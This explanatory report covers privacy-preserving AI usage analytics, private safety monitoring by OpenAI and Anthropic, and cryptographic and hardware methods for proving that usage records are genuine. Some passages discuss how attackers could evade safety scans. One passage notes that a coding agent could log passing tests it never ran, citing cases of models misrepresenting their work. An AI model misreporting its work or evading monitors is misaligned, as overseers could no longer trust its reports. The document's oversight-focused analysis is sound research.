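3. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.
4. If both are correct, the device encrypts its data so that only this program can decrypt it.

A trusted execution environment requires users to trust the chip. If the design has a flaw, or someone steals a signing key, an operator could read the data or sign a false statement without the user's device detecting it. Researchers have found such flaws before, and an operator can also physically tamper with servers it owns.

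Attestation requires users to trust the program as well. A matching hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the source code to find out what it does. Few users will do this, so most depend on experts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models on hardware that supports attestation. It warns that users must also trust outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

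### How Google's system works

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google built on this hardware. Suppose Marc, the bus driver with multiple sclerosis, records an appointment with his neurologist on his phone, and an app transcribes it. Google wants to know what people use the app for without reading any transcripts.

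1. Marc's phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, a program that runs in a TEE. The phone checks that the service's software and the access policy for his data both appear in a public transparency log, a list that nobody can change unnoticed.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches the access policy. The policy names the exact programs that may process the upload, the privacy limits *ε* and *δ*, and the number of results to which the upload may contribute.
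3. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted transcript and pass it along, but they cannot read it.
4. A labelling program in another TEE asks for the decryption key. The key service releases the key only if the program's attested hash matches the policy.
5. A language model reads the transcript and assigns a topic, such as "health". The program then resets the model so that Marc's words cannot affect the next person's label.
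6. A further approved program adds up the labels and applies differential privacy to the totals. The key service then lets Google decrypt the result.

Marc's phone has to check only the key service, which checks all the other programs. Google can therefore run the analysis days later, when the phone may be offline. The key service also records which uploads have already contributed to a result. Google could not erase this record by restarting the service, because that would also destroy the decryption keys.

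A simpler design would add noise on each phone before anything left it. For example, each phone could answer truthfully with 73% probability whether a recording concerns health, and give the opposite answer otherwise, which satisfies *ε* = 1. With a million phones, the noise in the corrected total would have a standard deviation of about 960. If a protected program instead counts the true answers and adds Laplace noise once, the standard deviation is about 1.4. The first method could not reliably detect a topic that occurs in 500 recordings, while the second would count it almost exactly.

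The phone could also label the transcript itself, but a phone can run only a small model, and the work would slow it down. Another approach splits each person's data between servers run by organisations that promise not to combine their parts. Cheu and colleagues object that this approach requires a lot of coordination and is vulnerable to fake participants.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can trace the entries in the public log to the access policies and the programs' source code, then rebuild the programs and check whether the hashes match, all without Google's cooperation. This shows which programs may open the uploads, how much noise they must add and how often an upload may be counted.

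The access policy does not specify the model's weights or instructions, which Google supplies when the analysis runs. Cheu and colleagues argue that privacy doesn't depend on them, because the noise protects Marc even if the instructions single out his transcript. But an outsider can therefore verify the privacy of a published total without knowing what question the model answered or how well it answered.

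The checks on Marc's side run in software on his phone. If the app also sent an unencrypted copy of the transcript elsewhere, no one could tell from the log. Someone would have to inspect the app or its network traffic to find out.

The paper also lists several things that the system does not guarantee:

- **Side channels.** The length of an encrypted upload, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory use can all reveal something about the content. A very long upload, for instance, suggests a long recording.
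- **Deletion times.** The key service erases each key after a set period, which makes the data unreadable, but it has no trusted clock. If Google set the clock far wrong, phones would stop uploading, so it has a reason to keep the right time. It could presumably still stop the clock once it had the uploads it wanted. Even then, only approved programs could open them.
- **False inputs.** An attacker can upload invented transcripts from fake phones. Differential privacy limits what the attacker learns about Marc, and the system caps the effect of each upload on a total. But 10,000 false uploads can still add 10,000 to a count.

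The privacy guarantee, like those of Urania and SHIP, covers one record (here, one upload) rather than one person, so it is weaker for someone who uploads often. Google plans to let the system group a person's uploads, for example by week, using an identifier inside the encrypted data.

### Use in practice

Google has used the system in production on its Recorder app. The paper charts the topics of transcripts, as labelled by Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that ran on ordinary AMD processors. Google designed the system to handle billions of uploads a day.

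Cheu and colleagues do not report the running cost, the accuracy of the labels or the value of *ε* in production, although the logged policies should reveal *ε*. The chart is evidence that the system runs, but it does not show how many recordings the model put under the wrong topic. Anthropic's test results for Clio don't apply to this system, because Clio used different models on different text.

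The paper's formulas make it possible to estimate one loss of data. The system must limit how many topics each upload can count towards. Too low a limit loses information from the totals, while too high a limit requires more noise. An analyst would normally choose the limit by looking at the data. Google's system instead sets aside a random part of the uploads and uses it to estimate the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload.

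The system needs about 5,000 uploads at *ε* = 1 to have a 90% chance of landing within ten percentile points of that target. Those uploads cannot count towards the final result. Losing them hardly matters in a study of a million uploads, but it would halve the usable data in a study of 10,000.

Even the choice of this limit needs noise to protect privacy. An attacker could add 82 invented uploads with one topic each and 17 with two each to Marc's upload. The exact 83rd percentile would then be 1 if Marc's transcript had one topic and 2 if it had two.

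### Safety checks on business traffic

Safety monitoring often requires an alert about one particular customer, and Google's system is built to prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic try to protect privacy by restricting what an alert contains and who may see the content behind it.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. When OpenAI previewed the system in August 2026, it was also developing an option to store the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and may share content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal against a decision.

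Such an alert can reveal very little text. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible alerts, so each would carry less information than two random letters. An alert could still reveal a serious suspicion about a named company. Customers also have to trust that OpenAI lets nothing else leave the system.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the system finds patterns without any employee reading the content until the paper appeared. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), but the white paper does not seem to have appeared by late November.

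With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review as separate options. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays within that company's environment.

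When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Help Net Security reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses. Anthropic's announcement in September mentioned only signals to the customer. According to Metz, Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot access the related data.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers in November. It is meant to hide content from OpenAI even while the model processes it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) cites a product page that promises confidential computing (the industry's term for computing in TEEs) with strict and verifiable controls. An OpenAI job advertisement also says its Private Computing team works with TEEs. But IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported on 26 November that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers taking part or a launch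 date.

| | Google's analytics system | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Encrypted on Google's servers | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers (planned in August) | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | In isolated hardware while the model runs |
| Who holds the keys | A key service in a TEE | The customer, in the planned option | The customer, if it chooses this | Not disclosed |
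| What leaves | Differentially private totals | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer, alert without content to Anthropic | Answers to the customer, other signals not disclosed |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, for the programs and privacy limits | No published means | Customers can log access to their storage | Promised, but no published method |

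A customer can see from the access log when Anthropic's software opened the stored conversations, but not what the software did with them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* similarly objects that both companies' safety systems have to decrypt and read the data, even if employees cannot see it. The article, which appeared before the public beta, notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

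Google's software reads people's data too, but outsiders can identify the programs that do so. Safety software would be harder to open to this kind of inspection. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues that TEEs and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. But he lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. Every update changes a program's hash, so customers would need a way to approve new versions quickly when attackers change tactics.

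Publishing the detection software could also help attackers evade it. Google's system suggests a compromise in which a public program would load a secret classifier into the TEE and allow only a category and a severity level to leave. Outsiders could then verify this limit without learning how the classifier works.

### What analysts lose when they cannot read examples

Suppose the model that transcribes Marc's recordings sometimes inserts drug doses that nobody mentioned. Someone who read 50 medical transcripts might notice a strange dose and look for more. An analyst who sees only that 12% of recordings concern health has no reason to suspect a problem.

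The analyst could ask a model to describe anything odd about each transcript and publish only the descriptions whose noisy counts pass a threshold. But the model might describe the same fault in several ways. Suppose 200 transcripts contain an invented dose, and the model uses ten descriptions 20 times each. With the threshold of 48.5 from the SHIP example, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of these descriptions is published. A single description used for all 200 would almost certainly be published.

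Analysts may not be able to go back to the same transcripts with a better question. The example access policy in Cheu and colleagues' appendix lets each upload contribute only once. After a first analysis of topics, an analyst who wanted to ask about invented doses would have to wait for new uploads.

Classifiers are also hard to correct if nobody can read what they flag. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier raised 1,450 flags, and about 1,000 of them were false. Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would barely change the total. But an analyst who cannot read the flagged conversations cannot find out that most of them are harmless, and has no human labels to use in correcting the total.

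The safety systems have a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff can do this review instead of Anthropic's, and Anthropic does not use the data to train its classifiers. A bank's staff might therefore dismiss the same kind of false alarm every week without the classifier improving.

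Separate storage may also make some attacks harder to detect. If each scan covers only one customer's data, an attacker who steals credentials from five companies could spread an operation across all of them, and each part might look harmless.

### Possible remedies

OpenAI can learn from conversations that customers share when they appeal, but these will be a biased sample. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts are false, and customers contest half of those. OpenAI would see 30 harmless conversations and could conclude that at least 30 of the alerts were false, but it couldn't tell how many of the other 70 were. Customers also have little reason to share evidence of real misuse by their own staff.

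Customers could instead report only how many alerts their staff confirmed. The developer would then learn what share of alerts were correct, without receiving any text. To estimate how many attacks the system missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of conversations that raised no alert. If they found no attacks in 3,000 of these conversations, the rule of three would still allow for a rate of one missed attack per 1,000.

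A customer's security team could also run a harmless simulated attack over several sessions and check whether it triggers an alert. This would test detection without exposing anyone's real work, but only for attacks that the team thought to simulate.

Developers can test classifiers on public or artificial conversations, but the error rates may differ in real traffic. Cheu and colleagues note that it is hard to find or generate substitute data that resembles the private data. To avoid this problem, a larger model could relabel a random sample of the real uploads inside the TEE, which would release only noisy counts of the larger model's disagreements with the classifier. However, both models might make the same mistake, such as treating a recorded television drama as a real medical appointment.

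Google plans to add differentially private clustering, which could group different descriptions of the same fault. It also plans to generate artificial data that resembles the real data, so that analysts have something to read. Google is adding support for Intel's TEEs and Nvidia's H100 chips to run the larger models that this work needs, which have more than 20 billion parameters. Artificial transcripts could show analysts a common fault, but could not reliably reproduce a fault that appeared in only one recording, because differential privacy limits the influence of any single upload.

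## Proving that records are genuine and complete

Outsiders can check which programs process the uploads in Google's analytics system, but not whether the uploads are genuine or whether any are missing. Ordinary logs have the same weakness. If a developer reports that 3,000 of last month's 10 million conversations (0.03%) contained dangerous medical advice, anyone who doesn't trust the developer needs evidence for five claims.

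| Claim | Who might cheat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the records (integrity) | Developer or deployer | Rewrites a dangerous answer after a complaint |
| Nobody left records out (completeness) | Developer, deployer or AI agent | Deletes embarrassing conversations, or acts through a tool that keeps no log |
| The named model wrote the answers | Deployer or reseller, sometimes the developer | Uses a cheap model and logs the name of an expensive one |
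| The records come from real use | Users, deployer or developer | Runs thousands of fake accounts |
| The published figure follows from the records | Developer | Draws several samples and publishes the most flattering result |

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A perfectly preserved log could consist entirely of fake conversations.

### Hashes and signatures

Hashes, the fingerprints that identify programs in remote attestation, can also protect records. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte hash for a record of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash. An auditor who received a record's hash in March can tell in June whether anyone has changed the record.

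The hash of a very short record can reveal its content. If a record contains only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. If they later delete the text and the number, the hash still shows that a record existed but reveals practically nothing about its content.

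A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A user can't pass off an invented conversation as real, because she can't produce the developer's signature. But the developer can sign an altered record as easily as the original. To detect such a change, someone else must receive the record's hash before the developer has a reason to alter it.

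### Hash trees and append-only logs

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many records into one:

1. The developer hashes each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left.

Changing any record changes the root. A log of 1,048,576 records needs 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that one record is in the log, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash from each round, which is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The checker hashes the record, combines the result with each neighbour in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

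In an append-only log, the developer publishes a new signed root at regular intervals, with a short proof that the new tree contains all the old records in the same order. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

A dishonest developer could show one root to auditors and a different one to users. Independent organisations can prevent this by collecting the roots and comparing them. The developer can still alter a record before publishing the first root that covers it. If it publishes roots every hour, it has up to an hour to do so.

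Hash trees also preserve false entries. A coding agent that writes its own log could record that all tests passed without having run them. OpenAI's "calculator hacking" cases showed that a model may misrepresent what it did, so an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. The log is safer if the software that runs the tools writes it and signs it with a key that the agent cannot reach.

### Receipts for missing records

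If a developer drops a conversation before hashing it, every proof for the remaining records is still valid, so checking the log cannot reveal the omission.

Receipts make some omissions detectable. At the end of a conversation, the developer's server sends the user's app a signed receipt, which contains the conversation's hash and a deadline for adding it to the log. After the deadline, the app asks for the 640-byte proof. If the developer cannot supply it, the receipt is evidence that the developer did not log the conversation as promised, and the user can show it without revealing what she wrote.

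If the developer drops 1% of records at random, checking 300 randomly chosen receipts against the log has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing record.

Much smaller omissions can still distort the rate of a rare event. Deleting half of the 3,000 conversations with dangerous advice would halve the published figure but remove only 0.015% of all records. Checking 300 receipts would have about a 4% chance of finding a gap, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 20,000 receipts.

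Even a very large check won't detect dropped records if they all belong to people without receipts. Suppose one user in ten has an app that stores receipts, and the users without one account for nine tenths of conversations. The developer could drop 1.1% of those users' conversations, which is 1% of the total, and auditors could check every receipt without finding a gap. The developer can tell who has receipts because its server issues them.

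Giving every user a receipt would fix part of this problem, as long as auditors choose which receipts to check only after the deadline. But a fraudster will not come forward with a receipt for a conversation about fraud. And when people use a model through a bank's app, the developer's receipt goes to the bank, so the developer and the bank could agree to leave out the same records.

Invoices offer another check, because business customers pay by the token. If their invoices add up to 10 billion tokens and the log accounts for 9.5 billion, 5% of the paid use is missing from the log. This check can't cover free use, which has no invoices.

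A log of hashes could also be used to measure the share of use that is unlogged, which is needed to calculate worst-case bounds on a rate. If the log kept a hash for every conversation, including deleted ones, outsiders could count how many had no text left. Customers with zero data retention would have to agree to the log keeping hashes of their conversations.

### Whether the named model answered

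The model name in a record is only text that some software wrote. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (combinations of a service and a model) from three of them.

The team sent each endpoint specially designed questions and compared the answers with a database of known models' answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check, and three more deviated substantially. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Anyone who used records from the shadow APIs to study Gemini's medical advice would have reached badly wrong conclusions.

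Zhang and colleagues caution that such a fingerprint supports a claim about which model answered but does not prove it. The results also do not extend to the other 14 services, and a service that passes could later switch models.

Providers can also serve a model badly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented Claude from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The records from those weeks may well have named the right model even though it was malfunctioning.

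### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments, they used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The test counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token, then calculates

distance = average match within the copy's answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two

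If answers match in 6 positions on average both within and between the sources, the distance is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If the average between the sources is only 4, the distance is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. Repeated draws from the trusted copy show how large a distance chance alone would produce.

In simulations with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It had to detect when a model had been quantised (its parameters stored less precisely to save money) or had hidden watermarks added to its text.

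Gao and colleagues then ran the test in summer 2024 on commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints as different from Meta's originals, and each audit cost less than $1. At a 5% false alarm rate, only one or two of the 31 would be flagged if they all served the originals, so most of the 11 probably did differ. The test does not show whether the reason was deliberate cost-cutting, a bug or an undisclosed watermark.

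An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare a service's answers with those from the official API or with the service's own earlier answers. A provider that recognises the test prompts can use the right model for only those prompts. Testing the service today also gives little evidence about last month's records.

### Recomputing recorded answers

Someone who has the model's parameters can check old records by feeding a recorded prompt and answer back through the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

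The checker cannot expect an exact match, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how busy the server is. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) allows for rounding by comparing only the largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least. While the model generates an answer, the provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens. The checker later recalculates the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in magnitude, or if the finer digits differ too much.

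In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while runs with secretly altered prompts produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests or in tests of swapped models, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters. Its fingerprints for 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take up about 80 gigabytes.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of computers its operators did not control. The operators could check a random sample of the work and penalise cheating. The computers' owners didn't know which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

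TOPLOC has trouble detecting small changes to a model. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit quantisation is hard to distinguish from normal rounding, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold did not detect quantisation successfully. A provider can also have a cheap model write the answer and then run the named model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint, because the fingerprint shows only that the named model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

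Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks whether recorded output came from the stated model and settings. Models usually choose each token partly at random, using noise generated from a starting number called a seed. If the record includes the seed, a checker can rerun the model and repeat every choice. More than 98% of the tokens then match. Where they don't, the checker measures how far its own choice outscored the recorded token. A narrow margin suggests a rounding difference, while many wide margins suggest a different model or settings.

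Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the model's working memory. The tests covered two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. On the largest, the basic method could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness when the provider and the checker used different chips.

Different software can also make an honest provider look suspicious. For the largest model, one honest setup differed from the reference about as much as the version with compressed memory did, so the team left it out of the main baseline. Checkers and providers would therefore have to agree in advance on which software an honest provider may use.

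Because these methods combine evidence from many tokens, they are better at catching a provider that always uses the wrong model than one that uses it for 1% of requests. The checker also needs the model's parameters and the conversation's text. For a closed model, only the developer and those it trusts have the parameters, and under zero data retention there may be no text left to check.

### Proofs of computation

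A provider can prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer, so a checker doesn't need to have the parameters or rerun the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the parameters, such as the root of a hash tree. It then expresses the model's calculations as equations and proves that they all hold.

The proofs rely on random checks. For example, to check that *A* × *B* = *C* for three large matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This is much faster than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* has only a tiny chance of passing if the entries of *r* come from a large enough range. A zero-knowledge proof works on similar principles but reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

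These proofs used to be practical only for small models, and they can still be slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model family, on 16 tokens took 104 to 526 seconds on a 32-thread processor.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much faster proofs for larger models. On one graphics processor, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. This is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving 10 million conversations of that length would cost $640,000 and take one processor 29 years, but proving a random sample of 300 would cost about $19.

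Solberg's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. This version and the original model had the same top token at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, because otherwise the proof would describe a calculation that did not produce their answers.

Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the parameters of a closed model, so Sable is meant for open-weight models.

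Anthropic has built a zero-knowledge proof system called FlashProve. According to Solberg, it hides the model's parameters and has produced proofs for answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. But by default each proof covers only one token, and FlashProve does not check random sampling.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider puts all of a model's intermediate values into a hash tree and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths. For Llama-2-7B, building the tree took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. However, the checker can miss cheating that changes only a few values.

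*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks to ordinary models without converting their values to whole numbers, and keeps the parameters hidden. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance must be this small because a cheating provider could secretly retry the proof up to 2⁶⁴ times until the checks missed every fault.

With these settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every answer and still pass. Catching a provider that gets 10% wrong takes 691 checks instead of 105, and producing the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song, an independent researcher, reports a proof that took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only more limited tests on larger models.

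### Hardware attestation

Remote attestation can link each answer to a model with less computation. A program in protected hardware hashes the parameters it loads, and the hardware signs a statement that links this hash to the prompt and the answer. A developer could store the statement with every record instead of checking only a sample, though people would still have to trust the chip.

Agents create a further gap because a protected area can contain an agent's model, local memory and access rules, but not the outside tools and services it uses (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*). An attested record could therefore show that an agent ordered a payment and received the reply "success", but not that any money moved. Forough and colleagues found no widely established system that protects an agent's work from end to end.

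### Fake accounts and resold access

Fake conversations can pass all the checks described so far. If a developer added 10 million harmless conversations of its own to 10 million real ones, each fake could have an unaltered record, a valid receipt and a proof that the named model answered. The reported rate of dangerous advice would fall from 0.03% to 0.015%. A rival could instead double the original rate by adding only 3,000 conversations that each drew dangerous advice.

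Counting users instead of conversations limits this kind of cheating. If 10,000 fake accounts each hold 1,000 conversations, they could supply half of a month's traffic but make up just 0.2% of accounts on a service with 5 million real users. Developers can make fake accounts more expensive by requiring a payment card, a phone number or an attested device, but these checks collect more personal data and exclude some real people.

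An auditor could also contact a random sample of account holders. If 300 of 1,000 reply and all 300 are real, anywhere from 0% to 70% of the sampled accounts could be fake, because the auditor can't tell a real person who ignores the message from a fake account.

Some automated traffic is real use by agents, but the developer's nightly tests can leave identical records, and the developer may supply the label that distinguishes tests from real use.

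Resellers cause the opposite problem by making many real people look like one user. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs run on open-source software for managing and redistributing access. If such a service does forward requests to the official model, the developer sees the reseller's account and probably the reseller's location. The developer's user counts and country figures will be wrong, even though every conversation is real.

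### From the records to the published figure

A developer can choose a flattering sample even if every record is genuine. A random sample of 20,000 conversations should contain about 6 of the 3,000 with dangerous advice. If the developer secretly draws 100 such samples, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will contain a single dangerous conversation or none. Publishing that sample would give an estimate of at most 500 dangerous conversations instead of 3,000.

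The developer can rule this out by publishing the log's root first and then choosing the sample with a random number that nobody could have known then, such as the result of a later public lottery. It should also settle the code, the definition of dangerous advice and the classifier in advance. An auditor with access to the records can then draw the same sample and repeat the calculation.

The labels may still change between runs, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If developers store the original labels in the log, auditors can repeat the arithmetic exactly and relabel a few conversations to see how often the labels differ.

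A proof of computation could cover the labelling too. At Sable's price, proving labels for 20,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $1,280. But Solberg's proofs assume that the verifier knows the prompt, so they would not suit private conversations. They would also show only that the classifier ran as claimed, not that its labels were right.

Protected hardware can keep the data private while it performs the calculation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other:

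1. Both check that the protected area is running the agreed software.
2. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. The system publishes this statement in a transparency log.
4. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that took the test.

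Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's protected hardware. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a graphics processor. They attribute the difference to the 4-bit format and a shorter context, not to the protection.

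The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. That is about 48 times as much, although the paper's introduction gives 21.7 times. The lower figure matches the relative cost of an ordinary processor without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

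The experiment used benchmark questions, not records of real use. The same design could label logged conversations if the signed statement also included the root of the log's hash tree. At the prototype's speed, one machine would need about four months to process 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

### Costs and remaining trust

| Claim | Method | Cost | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
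| Nobody altered the records | Append-only log | 640 bytes per proof in a log of a million records | The records were true when they entered the log, and everyone sees the same root |
| Nobody left records out | Receipts | 300 checks to find a random loss of 1%, about 20,000 for 0.015% | The people whose records are missing hold receipts and use them |
| The named model answered | Comparing samples of answers | Under $1 per endpoint in 2024, according to Gao and colleagues | The provider treats test prompts like any others |
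| The named model answered | Recomputing answers | One run through the model, plus 8 bytes per token with TOPLOC | The checker, who needs the parameters and the text |
| The named model answered | Proof of computation | 41 to 50 times the running time with Sable | The cryptography, and that customers received the whole-number version's answers |
| The named model answered | Hardware attestation | 2.2 times an ordinary processor in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | The chip maker, and any tools outside the protected area |
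| The records come from real use | Payment or device checks, contacting users | More personal data, and many people who don't reply | Nobody has found a cheap way to create accounts that pass |
| The figure follows from the records | Rerunning fixed code on a publicly random sample | The original calculation again, plus access to the records | The auditor, and the accuracy of the classifier |
| The figure follows from the records | Attested calculation | About 48 times a graphics processor in the same prototype | The chip maker, and the accuracy of the classifier |

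## Letting outsiders check the data

For now, outsiders mostly depend on what the developer lets them see. Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Anka Reuel on the usage reports of Anthropic and OpenAI: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Cryptographic proofs could one day show that a developer's log is genuine and complete.

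Arrangements for outside access differ in who chooses the sample, what the outsiders can read, who can block publication, and whether the outsiders could discover that something was missing. An arrangement may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an auditor who can read every conversation in a sample can check the labels, but not the overall rate if the developer picked the sample.

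### Anthropic's pilot with three research groups

In spring 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had done so with any AI company's data. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University studied how people divide work with Claude, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose the groups for their expertise and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot.

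The groups wrote the questions, but Anthropic ran the analysis. For each group, it drew about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and processed them with Clio, its system for summarising conversations in clusters. The groups received only the descriptions and counts that Clio produced. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude chat service, while METR studied Claude Code over a period that included a model release, to compare usage before and after.

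With 250,000 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of error for a share of 50% is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the sample's omissions matter more than sampling error. All the conversations came from consumer plans, and METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The restriction to consumer plans is a particular problem for METR's study, because many professional programmers probably use a coding agent through their employer's account.

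Each group first tested its questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, where it could compare the results with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic does, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. The outside groups couldn't reword a question many times over several weeks, as Anthropic's own researchers can, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

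Anthropic's staff read each cluster description before sharing it. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, which contained 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the groups why. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse but held back descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. These changes hardly affect a study of office work, but they could make a study of how people evade safeguards unreliable. If 2% of the conversations in Stanford's untouched clusters involved evasion, and all of those in its altered or removed clusters did too, the true share would be about 6.2%.

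The contracts let Anthropic review the groups' findings on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic could not object to a finding for being unflattering. It asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its method, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. Anthropic also published the exact outputs the groups received, so anyone can repeat their calculations.

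The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude's answers were warmer. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. Neither Oxford nor METR had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August.

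All of these findings depend on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, warm or positive. Anthropic's published accuracy tests of Clio covered only the topics of conversations, and the company says not to cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It also warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. For example, Claude may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contains no hedging. Anthropic therefore recommends against using the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs.

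In one outside check, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. But estimates can be perfectly correlated with the true times and still all be twice as long, which would double the apparent speed-up.

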